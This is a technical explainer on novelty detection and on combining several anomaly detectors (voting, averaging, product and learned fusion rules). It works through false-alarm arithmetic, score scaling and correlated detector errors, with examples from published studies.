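# Combining novelty detectors to monitor deployed machine learning systems

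## What is a novelty detector, and why does one alone raise so many false alarms?

Novelty detection means recognising items unlike those a system normally handles. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, factories to notice machines that are starting to fail, and network operators to spot intruders. Engineers who run a machine learning system can apply the same methods to users' requests, or to the numbers the model computes internally while it answers.

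A novelty detector is a model fitted only to normal data. The normal baseline is that data, or the distribution behind it. The detector gives each new item a novelty score, which is higher the less the item resembles the baseline, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is some small number. This definition considers only rarity, and many rare things are harmless. The field is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or one-class classification. Some authors draw fine distinctions between these terms, but the methods are essentially the same, as Ruff and colleagues point out.

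The usual alternative to a novelty detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal operation and failure. It learns the boundary between the two classes, which works well as long as new failures resemble the labelled ones. Often, though, nobody has the labels. Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis that laid out much of the subject, gives the example of machine monitoring. Measurements of a healthy machine cost almost nothing, but a full set of fault measurements would require someone to destroy the machine in every possible way. A two-class classifier also has to assign every object to one of its two classes, even an object that belongs to neither. In an example from TU Delft's *One-class Classification*, a classifier that separates apples from pears labels an odd outlying object a pear.

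A detector trained only on normal data has examples from just one side of the boundary between normal and anomalous. Tax observes that this makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction, and harder still to decide which measurements to use. Ruff and colleagues report that adding labelled anomalies to the training data, where some exist, can improve detection considerably. Training data collected from a running system also usually contain a few unnoticed anomalies, so the detector learns to treat similar cases as normal.

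### Three families of score

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Density methods estimate how probable an item is under the normal baseline and give improbable items high scores. In the simplest version, the engineer fits one Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) to the normal data and measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Its square is

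D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ their covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

Suppose an imaginary machine has an average temperature of 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, and an average pressure of 10 bar, with a standard deviation of 1. The two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If t and p are a reading's departures from the two averages, the formula becomes D² = (t² − 3.2tp + 4p²) / 1.44. A reading of 63 degrees and 11.5 bar gives D² = 2.5. A reading of 63 degrees and 8.5 bar gives 22.5, even though both values are as far from average as before, because this machine rarely has low pressure when it is hot. If the normal data follow a Gaussian, about 29% of them score above 2.5, and only about one in 77,000 scores above 22.5.

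Real data seldom form a single ellipse. A Gaussian mixture adds several bell curves together, each with its own centre and spread, so it can fit data that fall into groups. Parzen estimation places a small bell curve on every training item and estimates the density at a new point as the average height of all these curves there. The user has to choose only the width of the curves. Because the method is so flexible, it needs more data, and the number of samples required for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is also slow, since the detector must compare every new item with the whole training set.

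Distance and boundary methods avoid estimating a density. Their rationale, which Tax takes from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, is that with limited data one should not solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one, and a detector needs only the edge of the normal region. The k-means method summarises the normal data by k centres. The algorithm starts from random positions, assigns each training item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until the centres settle. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest centre. (Tax files k-means under reconstruction, since the nearest centre acts as a crude copy of the item.)

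The local outlier factor compares the density of data around an item with the density around its nearest neighbours, typically 10 to 50 of them. An item one unit from a tight cluster whose members lie a tenth of a unit apart therefore gets a high score, while an item one unit from its neighbours in a sparse region, where such gaps are common, gets an unremarkable score.

Support vector data description, which Tax developed, draws the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data. It looks for a centre c and a radius R that minimise

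R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where n is the number of training items and ξᵢ measures how far item i sticks out of the sphere. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the price of leaving items outside: a small ν makes exclusion expensive and the sphere large. The score is the distance from the centre. A mathematical device called a kernel lets the sphere bend into other shapes when one maps it back to the original measurements.

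Reconstruction methods detect anomalies by compressing inputs and measuring how well they can be rebuilt. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Training it on normal data alone should teach it a compression that suits normal items and fits others badly, so the score is the reconstruction error ‖f(x) − x‖², where f(x) is the network's output. The width of the middle layer is critical because a layer as wide as the input lets the network copy whatever it receives, reproducing anomalies as accurately as normal items.

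### What normal data can and cannot fix

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal items that score above it, and the detection rate is the share of the sought items that do. (Tax counts the normal class as the positive one, so in the thesis a "false positive" is an anomaly that slipped through, the reverse of the usage here.)

An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using only normal data. The engineer holds some of the data out of training as a calibration set, scores it, and places the threshold so that the desired share of scores lies above it. With 10,000 calibration items and a target of 1%, a hundred should exceed the threshold. For the imaginary machine, the 1% threshold under a Gaussian baseline is D² = 9.21.

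Unlike the false-alarm rate, the detection rate depends on which fault occurs. Suppose one fault drives the machine to 63 degrees and 8.5 bar, and another to 63 degrees and 11.5 bar. At a threshold of 9.21, the detector always catches the first fault and always misses the second, with the same false-alarm rate in both cases. No amount of data from healthy machines would show which fault is coming. Ruff and colleagues note that anyone can achieve a false-alarm rate of zero by drawing a large enough ball around all the data, and that the difficulty is keeping misses low at the same time.

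The usual way around this is to assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible items. The best boundary is then the one that encloses the normal data in the smallest volume. One could also test a detector by generating artificial anomalies on that assumption and counting how many it catches. Tax shows why this fails when there are many measurements, by comparing a sphere with the cube that just contains it. The sphere fills most of the cube in two dimensions, but only about a quarter of one percent of it in ten. Nearly every artificial anomaly therefore lands far from the normal data, and even a poor detector appears almost perfect, although real failures may lie much closer.

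Researchers who have labelled anomalies for testing often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this can also make it misleading for monitoring. If every anomaly outscores exactly 98% of normal items, the AUROC is 0.98, yet a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches no anomalies. Tax's comparisons average over false-alarm rates between 5% and 50%, which is sensible for small datasets but well above any rate that would be practical for a busy service.

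### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, 10 of which are the kind its operators want to find. Their detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 8 of the 10, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms a day on the other 999,990 requests, so roughly one alarm in 1,250 is real. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 330 hours of work every day.

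The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of requests that are of the kind sought, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With π at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. A perfect detection rate would raise the daily catch from 8 to 10 and leave the 10,000 false alarms where they were. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference:

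| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 8 | 44% |

Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught all 20 of those records, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson acknowledges that the traffic figures are assumptions, but a 1% false-alarm rate would still be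 too high if they changed moderately. Axelsson also believed, but had not measured, that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

The table makes the detector look better than it is, because it holds the detection rate at 80% while the false-alarm rate falls a thousandfold. The only way to cut false alarms with a single detector is to raise the threshold, which also loses some real detections. For the imaginary machine, cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 means raising the threshold from 9.21 to about 23, so the hot, low-pressure reading, which scores 22.5, no longer raises an alarm.

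### Why one description of normal is not enough

With correctly set thresholds, a good detector and a bad one have the same false-alarm rate, but the bad one misses more failures. Operators must therefore accept more false alarms from the bad detector to catch a given failure. A detector's quality depends largely on how accurately it models normal data.

A detector's model of normal data never matches the data exactly, and each method errs differently. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data shaped like one large and one small crescent. A single Gaussian covers both with one ellipse and so treats the empty space between them as normal. Parzen estimation follows the crescents more closely, but it uses one width for all its bell curves and tends to blur data that vary on two scales. A neural density model fits best of the three but still joins the crescents with a bridge where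 no data lie. Reconstruction methods have a different weakness, since an autoencoder may reproduce some anomalies very well and so fail to flag them.

Tax found similar unevenness in real vibration measurements from a water pump run at various speeds and loads. When the training data covered only four of six operating situations, the Gaussian detector failed and the Parzen and nearest-neighbour detectors deteriorated, while support vector data description still performed well. When it covered every speed but at only one load, the nearest-neighbour detector did best and support vector data description did relatively poorly. When it covered only one speed, all four detectors did poorly. The datasets were small, one with just 41 training items, so the exact ranking means little. But the best detector depended on which part of normal operation was missing from the training data, and an engineer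 choosing a detector seldom knows this.

Tax therefore argues that keeping only the detector that did best in testing may discard useful information from the others. For example, a legitimate but unusual request might score high on Mahalanobis distance because it lies far from the mean, but low on the local outlier factor because it has many close neighbours in the baseline. A real anomaly might score high on both. If this pattern is common, a fusion rule, which combines the outputs of several detectors into one score or decision, can remove many of the false alarms while keeping most of the detections. It can remove few false alarms if the detectors flag the same normal items.

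## By what rules can several detectors be combined?

The most obvious fusion rule is to average the detectors' scores, but raw scores come on incompatible scales. Suppose the engineer in charge of the imaginary machine runs three detectors on it: the squared Mahalanobis distance D², the local outlier factor and an autoencoder. One reading lies far from the average, so its D² is high, but it has close neighbours in the normal baseline and the autoencoder reproduces it fairly well. With invented figures for the last two detectors, the scores are:

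| | D² | Local outlier factor | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on normal data | 2 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation on normal data | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 9.21 | 1.33 | 0.087 |
| This reading | 10 | 1.15 | 0.07 |

The average of the three raw scores is 3.74, and nearly all of it comes from D². If the reconstruction error were ten times as large, which would be an extreme anomaly, the average would rise only to 3.95.

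Scores can also run in opposite directions, since a log-density is high for normal items while a reconstruction error is high for anomalies. *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) compared several common methods on one small artificial dataset. Local outlier factor scores stayed between 0 and 6, with ordinary items near 1. A method based on the angles between an item and pairs of other items gave scores from 0 to over 80,000, with low scores marking the outliers. Even with a single method, a score that indicates an outlier in one dataset may be ordinary in another.

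### Putting the scores on one scale

The usual remedy is to standardise each score using its mean m and standard deviation σ on normal data:

z = (s − m) / σ

The engineer should compute m and σ on a calibration set, because a detector tends to score its own training data too low. The reading above has standardised scores of 4.0, 0.5 and 1.5, which can sensibly be averaged.

However, standardising ignores the shape of each distribution. If a score followed a bell curve, only about one normal reading in 30,000 would reach z = 4. But D² has a long upper tail, so about one normal reading in 150 does. The same z from two detectors can therefore correspond to very different degrees of rarity. A few unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set also inflate m and σ, which makes real anomalies look milder. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) proposes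 a scaling designed to give outliers better probability estimates.

Kriegel and colleagues turn z into a rough probability of being an outlier, max{0, erf(z/√2)}, where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as z increases from 0. They deliberately give every below-average item a value of zero, since the order of ordinary items hardly matters. The formula also compresses high scores, so z = 4 becomes 0.9999 and anything higher is practically indistinguishable from 1.

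Tax uses another mapping for detectors whose score is a distance d:

p = exp(−d/s)

Here p is high for normal items. Tax sets s to the average distance in the normal data, so an item at zero distance gets 1 and an item at the average distance gets 0.37. The example reading's three scores become 0.007, 0.35 and 0.17. This mapping uses the scores' mean but ignores their spread, which suits a distance that starts at zero but doesn't suit the local outlier factor. In this example, a local outlier factor of 2 would be nine standard deviations above the mean, yet it maps to 0.16, a much milder value than the 0.007 for D² = 10, which is four standard deviations above its mean.

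Ranks require no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The engineer replaces each score with the share of calibration scores below it, so that 0.99 means the same for every detector. Conformal p-values are built from the same ranks. However, ranks discard distance, so a score above every calibration score gets the top rank whether it is slightly higher or a thousand times higher.

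Kriegel and colleagues tested how much scaling matters by combining four detectors, all based on distances to neighbours. One test used network connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 competition, and the other used 50,000 images, of which 1,508 showed rare objects. The figures are AUROCs:

| Treatment of the scores | Network records | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 0.910 | 0.771 |
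| Each item's most anomalous rank | 0.905 | 0.755 |
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.939 | 0.805 |
| Mean of rough probabilities | 0.941 | 0.800 |

Standardising the scores clearly helped, and then converting them to probabilities made little difference. Ranks did worst in both tests, though this may be partly because they were combined by taking the most anomalous rank instead of the mean. The gain on the images disappeared (0.790 with and without scaling) when the ensemble consisted only of local outlier factors with different neighbourhood sizes, whose scores are already similar in scale. The detectors learned from unlabelled data that included the outliers, so the results are evidence about scaling but little evidence of how well detectors trained only on normal data would do.

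### Rules fixed in advance

Once the scores are on one scale, the engineer can combine the detectors with a rule that needs no further training. Some rules apply each detector's own threshold and count the alarms, while others combine the scores and apply one threshold to the result. In the table below, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 1 if the corresponding detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, z is a standardised score, and p comes from the exponential mapping.

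| Rule | Formula | Result for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector (OR) | alarm if a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 1 | alarm |
| All detectors (AND) | alarm if a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 3 | no alarm |
| k of n, here 2 of 3 | alarm if a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2 | no alarm |
| Mean score | (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3 | 2.0 |
| Maximum score | max(z₁, z₂, z₃) | 4.0 |
| Weighted sum | w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ | 1.6 with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Mean of p | (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3 | 0.18 |
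| Product of p | p₁ × p₂ × p₃ | 0.0004 |

For comparison, a reading with three exactly average scores would have a mean p of 0.37 and a product of 0.05. The last two rules raise an alarm when the result is low. Every rule that outputs a score needs its own threshold, which the engineer sets by running the whole combination on the calibration set. The old 1% thresholds can't be reused, because the false-alarm rate of a combination depends on how often the detectors wrongly flag the same normal items.

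Counting alarms is easy to explain to whoever reviews them, but it discards information. Three detectors can produce only four counts, and a reading that barely crosses a threshold adds as much to the count as one that exceeds it a hundredfold.

The words "and" and "or" cause some confusion in this literature because many authors describe how detectors accept normal items, not how they raise alarms. Tax calls the product an AND rule, since an item passes only if every detector accepts it. In terms of alarms this resembles OR, because a strong rejection by one detector is enough to raise an alarm. Tax gives the example of a system that recognises apples by shape and smell. Mud on an apple spoils the smell but not the shape, so the product rejects the apple while the mean may still accept it. The better rule depends on whether the user wants to accept muddy apples.

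There is a theoretical case for both rules. If the detectors measure independent things, the probability density of all the measurements together is the product of the separate densities:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | normal) = p(x₁ | normal) × p(x₂ | normal) × p(x₃ | normal)

If anomalies are also spread evenly over the space of possible items, a low product marks an anomaly exactly. If the detectors all estimate the same quantity from the same measurements, each with its own random error, averaging cancels some of the errors. The product is much more sensitive to these errors when a probability is small. For example, if the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and one detector reports the last as 0.02, the product doubles but the mean rises by about half a percent.

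A more important weakness of the mean of p for monitoring is that it accepts too large a region. If two of three distance-based detectors place an item at the centre of the normal data and the third places it extremely far away, its mean p is 0.67. That is well above the 0.37 of an average item, so any threshold low enough to accept the average item also accepts this one. A more extreme third score would not lower the mean any further. The product, however, is nearly zero. Multiplying values of exp(−d/s) gives the same ranking as adding the scaled distances d/s, so the product rule does not limit the influence of one extreme distance in this way.

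### Eleven detectors on handwritten digits

Tax tested these rules on 2,000 handwritten digits taken from old maps of a Dutch public utility. Each experiment treated one digit as normal. The detectors were trained on 100 images of that digit and tested on 100 images of every digit, so 900 of the 1,000 test images were anomalies. Tax described each image in four ways: by its pixels, its profile, and two sets of shape measurements called Zernike moments and Fourier descriptors. Tax used eleven detectors, including the Gaussian, Parzen, nearest-neighbour and k-means detectors, support vector data description and an autoencoder, and set each detector's threshold to reject 10% of normal images.

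Tax compared five rules: the mean of the estimated probabilities, their product, and three forms of voting. The voting rules were the plain share of votes, a weighted share in which an acceptance counts as 0.9 and a rejection as 0.1, and the product of those weighted votes. All three gave similar results, so only the plain vote appears below. The error measure is the share of anomalies missed, integrated over false-alarm rates from 5% to 50%. Multiplied by 100, it ranges from 0 when no anomalies are missed to 45 when all are.

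One way to build an ensemble is to combine different detectors that all use the same measurements. With the digit 0 as normal, the errors were:

| Measurements | Best single detector | Votes | Mean of p | Product of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zernike | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fourier | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Profile | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Pixels | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

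Here the product rule matched or beat the best single detector every time. Voting did much worse than the best detector on two of the four sets of measurements, presumably because many mediocre detectors outvoted one good one. An engineer without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which single detector was best, so a combination that does slightly worse than that detector is still acceptable.

Results for the other digits were less consistent. On the Zernike measurements, no rule improved on the best single detector when the normal digit was 3 or 9. On the Fourier measurements, where most detectors did poorly, combining helped for only a few digits. For the digit 8, some probability estimates were exactly zero, and the error of the product rose to 45.00, the worst possible value, while voting had an error of 0.72. The mean also failed completely. Tax also attributes this to the zeros, although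 a few zeros alone should not ruin an average.

The product's success on identical measurements surprised Tax, because theory recommends averaging in that situation and many of the probabilities were crude. The explanation Tax offers is that the detectors made largely uncorrelated errors. With the digit 1 as normal, the product for normal images was tiny, around 10⁻⁹, but for anomalies it was around 10⁻³¹. (In practice an engineer would add logarithms, since a computer can round a long product of small numbers down to zero.)

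Tax also built ensembles the other way round, using four copies of one type of detector, each trained on a different set of measurements. For the digit 0 the errors almost vanished under every rule. The digit 1 was harder and shows more clearly how the rules differ. The best single detector had an error of 1.07, and the combined ones did as follows:

| Type of detector | Votes | Mean of p | Product of p |
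|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Parzen | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Support vector data description | 5.79 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

The product rule was again the best or close to it for most detectors. For the digit 3, where the best single detector had an error of 1.63, combining across measurements almost always helped. The exceptions were some combinations of nearest-neighbour detectors or support vector data descriptions, so combining four poor detectors of the same type can evidently still give poor results.

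With the Gaussian and Parzen detectors, the mean did worse than voting, probably because of differences in scale. Tax applied the exponential mapping to detectors that output distances but used densities as they were. Densities computed from different measurements can differ by many orders of magnitude, and the largest then dominates their mean. Such differences in scale don't affect the product's ranking, because multiplying one detector's densities by a constant multiplies every item's product by the same constant.

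An error of 0.00 does not show that the product would work at one false alarm in 10,000, because 100 normal test images are too few to measure a rate below 1%. The product is also not always the most accurate rule. *Experiments on distance measures for combining one-class classifiers* (Krawczyk and Woźniak, 2012) applied the same five rules to five small datasets, using ensembles of five support vector detectors that each saw a random selection of the measurements. With Euclidean distances, the weighted vote was the most accurate rule on four datasets and the product of probabilities on none, though the margins were mostly a few percentage points. The choice of distance measure, which is applied before the exponential mapping, mattered about as much as the choice of rule. On breast cancer data, the accuracy of the weighted vote ranged from 82% to 87% depending on the distance measure, and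 no measure was best on every dataset.

### Rules learned from normal data

A fixed rule ignores how the detectors' scores usually relate to one another. The engineer can learn this from normal data by treating each item's scores as a new set of measurements, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃), and fitting a second novelty detector to them. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, with the squared Mahalanobis distance measured from the average score vector of normal items. The normal score vectors should come from data that was not used to train the first detectors. Otherwise, the second detector will be fitted to lower scores than normal items will receive in use.

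*Algorithm Fusion in Novelty Detection* describes this approach using two algorithms that detect changes in a system. One checks whether the prediction errors of a Kalman filter, which continually forecasts a system's next measurement, still look like random noise. The other examines the residuals of a different statistical test. The paper proposes estimating the density of the paired outputs, but uses kernel principal component analysis instead of an explicit density estimate. This method finds the main, possibly curved, patterns of variation in the data, which provide a boundary around the normal region. The combined detector performed notably better than either algorithm alone.

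Learning the normal region of the scores can have the unexpected effect of making a reading look less unusual when a second detector also gives it a high score. The example reading has standardised scores of 4.0, 0.5 and 1.5. If the scores from D² and the local outlier factor have a correlation of 0.8 on normal data, and the autoencoder's score is unrelated to either, the squared distance of the score vector is 38.5. Raising the local outlier factor's score from 0.5 to 3.2 reduces the squared distance to about 18, because the rule treats disagreement between two detectors that normally agree as itself a warning sign.

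A learned rule that responds to disagreement between detectors may be useful if some failures are missed by one detector and caught by another. But a harmless, unusual request may well produce the same disagreement, in which case the rule makes the false alarm worse. The rule can learn to ignore such requests only if the normal baseline contains enough of them. A Gaussian fitted to the scores will also flag an item whose scores are all unusually low. An engineer may want to prevent this by counting only upward deviations.

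*Combining One-Class Classifiers via Meta Learning* (Menahem, Rokach and Elovici, 2013) describes a more elaborate learned rule, called TUPSO. It divides the normal data into several parts, trains the detectors on all but one part, and uses them to score the remaining part. It repeats this until every item has scores from detectors that were not trained on it. From each item's scores it computes eight summaries: sums of votes and of predictions, weighted sums that also use squares and logarithms, and three variances that measure how much the detectors disagree. A final one-class detector learns which combinations of these summaries are normal. TUPSO then retrains the original detectors on all the data.

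TUPSO therefore has two things that fixed rules lack: an estimate of how much disagreement is normal, and weights that depend on each detector's estimated quality. However, the weights don't show which detector would catch more anomalies. Since there are no anomalies to test on, Menahem and colleagues adapt formulas that other researchers had devised for estimating accuracy from incomplete labels. One of them is r²/P, where r is the share of normal items a detector accepts and P is the share of all items it accepts. If every available item is normal, P equals r and the formula reduces to r. Menahem and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend using the formula because r tracks accuracy when anomalies are very rare. Their other estimate also rises with r as long as most items are assumed to be normal. A detector that accepted everything would therefore receive the greatest weight, and detectors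 with equal false-alarm rates would receive equal weights.

They tested TUPSO on 40 datasets, with six detectors in each ensemble, and ranked seven methods by AUROC on every dataset. A rank of 1 is best:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TUPSO | 1.4 |
| Product | 2.9 |
| Single detector with the best estimated quality | 3.6 |
| Mean vote | 4.5 |
| Detector picked at random | 4.5 |
| Majority vote | 4.8 |
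| Maximum | 6.3 |

TUPSO ranked first or tied for first on 28 of the 40 datasets. The product was the only fixed rule with a better average rank than picking a detector at random, which fits Tax's results. The maximum rule takes the highest probability of being normal, so one detector that rates an anomaly as normal could cause it to be missed. This rule's AUROC was close to chance on many datasets. Taking the maximum of novelty scores would be the opposite rule, because a high novelty score marks an input as abnormal.

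TUPSO didn't significantly outperform the best single detector for each dataset, identified afterwards using labels. Matching that detector without labels would still be valuable. But 34 of the 40 datasets were ordinary classification problems in which Menahem and colleagues kept two classes and treated one as normal, so the anomalies formed a coherent group and were often common. The other six came from the KDD Cup network records and are closer to monitoring. TUPSO ranked first on four of those six, and on one of the four its AUROC was 0.995, against 0.897 for the product. On one of the other two, it lost to both the product and the single detector with the best estimated quality.

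In preliminary experiments, the same researchers tried the simpler idea of learning directly from score vectors. Accuracy fell when they gave the final detector these raw predictions, either alone or together with the eight summaries. They also chose the type of final detector because it had outperformed three others "on the evaluation set". If that set contained labelled anomalies, which they would need to measure AUROC, the labels influenced the design even though no detector was trained on them.

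### Where labelled anomalies enter

Standardising, ranking, voting, averaging, multiplying and fitting a density to score vectors all need only normal data. Learning from data which detectors catch failures best, and weighting them accordingly, also requires labelled failures, because normal data contain no information about detection rates. Without labels, an engineer can set the weights in the sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ equal, fix them from prior knowledge, or reduce the weight of detectors whose scores largely duplicate one another on normal data. If labelled failures are available, the engineer can learn the weights, for instance by fitting a logistic regression that separates normal items from failures. Kriegel and colleagues describe an earlier ensemble that learned its weights in this partly supervised way, but use a plain average in their own method to avoid depending on labels.

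A combination with learned weights may well catch more of the failures used to choose those weights. But it has the same limitation as an ordinary classifier, because it depends on which failures were labelled. If they were all overheating faults, a detector that responds only to pressure faults will have almost no weight when the first pressure fault occurs. The same can happen less visibly when an engineer tries ten fusion rules on a labelled test set and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. Each detector has still learned only from normal data, but the choice of rule depends on the failures in the test set.

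## When does combining detectors reduce false alarms?

Whether a fusion rule reduces false alarms depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes. For example, three novelty detectors might each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. We first assume that their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm or miss by one detector doesn't change the probability that another makes the same error.

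All three detectors flag a normal request with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. At least two flag it with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%, and at least one does with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Putting 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.05 and 0.95 gives the detection rates. The last two columns apply these rates to the service described earlier, with its million requests and 10 real cases a day:

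| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 80% | 50,000 | 8 |
| All three (AND) | 0.0125% | 51.2% | 125 | 5 |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 89.6% | 7,250 | 9 |
| Any (OR) | 14.3% | 99.2% | 142,600 | 10 |

Raising an alarm only when at least two of the three detectors fire is the only one of the three rules that improves both the detection rate and the false alarm rate over a single detector. Requiring all three to fire (AND) cuts false alarms by a factor of 400 but loses more than a third of the detections. Raising an alarm when any detector fires (OR) catches nearly everything but almost triples the false alarms.

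A majority vote moves probabilities further from 50%, so it lowers a 5% false-alarm rate and raises an 80% detection rate. It also lowers a detection rate that starts below 50%. If each of three detectors caught only 30% of anomalies, a majority vote would catch 21.6%. This is a problem for monitoring because detectors with thresholds strict enough for a busy service may well miss most anomalies.

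### When detectors share their mistakes

Detectors are rarely independent, because they often learn from the same normal baseline and a legitimate request in an unusual format may trigger all of them. A simple model is that all three detectors give the same output with probability c, and otherwise their outputs are independent. Two detectors with false-alarm rate f then both flag a normal item with probability cf + (1 − c)f². This exceeds f², the probability under independence, by cf(1 − f). Since f(1 − f) is the variance of a single detector's alarms, c is the correlation between the alarms of any two detectors.

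The false-alarm rate of a combination is now c × 5% plus (1 − c) times its rate under independence, and the detection rate works the same way with 80%:

| c | AND: false alarms | AND: detections | Two of three: false alarms | Two of three: detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 51.2% | 0.725% | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.51% | 54.1% | 1.15% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 65.6% | 2.9% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

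At c = 1, the three detectors are copies of one another, so combining them gains nothing. Even a correlation of c = 0.1 makes AND's false-alarm rate about 40 times what it would be if the detectors were independent. Adding more detectors of the same kind would barely help, because the rate can't fall below c × 5% however many there are.

Martinez (2026) gives formulas for the three rules under approximate independence. The paper's method, *VSCOUT*, removes outliers from historical process data and flags an item when at least two of its four indicators do. If each indicator had a 5% false-alarm rate and they were independent, multiplying the rates within each of the six pairs and adding the results would give a combined rate of about 1.5%. Martinez treats this calculation only as a rough guide, because two of the indicators come from the same autoencoder and tend to be positively correlated.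 With a correlation of 0.5, those two alone would both flag 2.6% of normal items, more than the 1.5% predicted for the whole rule.

Pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine the combined false-alarm rate of three detectors either. For example, false alarms might always come in pairs: 2.5% of normal items trigger only detectors A and B, 2.5% only A and C, and 2.5% only B and C. Each detector still has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the correlation between any two is 0.47. If an alarm requires two of the three detectors, the simple model predicts a false-alarm rate of 2.75%, but the actual rate is 7.5%, higher than for one detector alone. Of the three rules, only AND can never have a higher false-alarm rate than any of its detectors, because it flags only items that all of them flag.

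### Normal items and anomalies

Detectors may agree closely on normal items but hardly at all on anomalies, or the reverse, so c needs a separate value for each. Correlation on normal items limits how much combining detectors reduces false alarms, and correlation on anomalies limits how much it improves detection. For example, if an alarm requires two of three detectors to flag an item, a correlation of 0.5 on normal items alone gives a false alarm rate of 2.9% and a detection rate of 89.6%. The same correlation on anomalies alone gives 0.725% and 84.8%.

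AND, by contrast, works better when the detectors catch the same anomalies. If all three caught the same 80% of anomalies but made independent false alarms, AND would keep the 80% detection rate and still have a false-alarm rate of 0.0125%.

The engineer can use a calibration set of normal requests to measure the dependence between detectors' false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, each detector raises about 5,000 alarms on 100,000 normal requests. Any two should coincide on about 250 requests if their errors are independent, and on about 2,600 if the correlation between their alarms is 0.5. Counting how often the whole combination raises an alarm is even simpler and requires no model of the dependence. The engineer has to repeat the count whenever the thresholds change. For example, if two detectors' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their alarms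 is about 0.2 at a 5% false-alarm rate but only about 0.05 at 0.1%. Scores with heavier tails may behave quite differently.

Normal data contain no information about how detectors agree on anomalies. Even if an engineer knew that each of three detectors caught 80% of anomalies, a rule requiring at least two to raise an alarm could catch anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how their misses overlapped. A rule requiring all three (AND) could catch anywhere from 40% to 80%.

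In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect intruders from records of how programs, files and network connections interact on a computer. They compared how two existing detectors, MAGIC and Orthrus, scored entities known to be malicious. MAGIC scores the entities themselves, and Orthrus scores the interactions between them. Most of the malicious entities that were caught scored high on exactly one detector, and none scored high on both. An AND rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores are high, would therefore have missed all of them.

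The detectors in an ensemble may all miss the same subtle anomaly. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) examined faults of different severity, including faults in an industrial chiller. Disagreement within an ensemble helped reveal moderate faults but was less useful for the mildest ones, which are so close to normal operation that every member may accept them, in which case voting cannot detect them. The ensembles consisted mainly of classifiers trained on labelled faults, so this is not direct evidence about novelty detectors, but faults that look almost normal are presumably hard for those to detect too.

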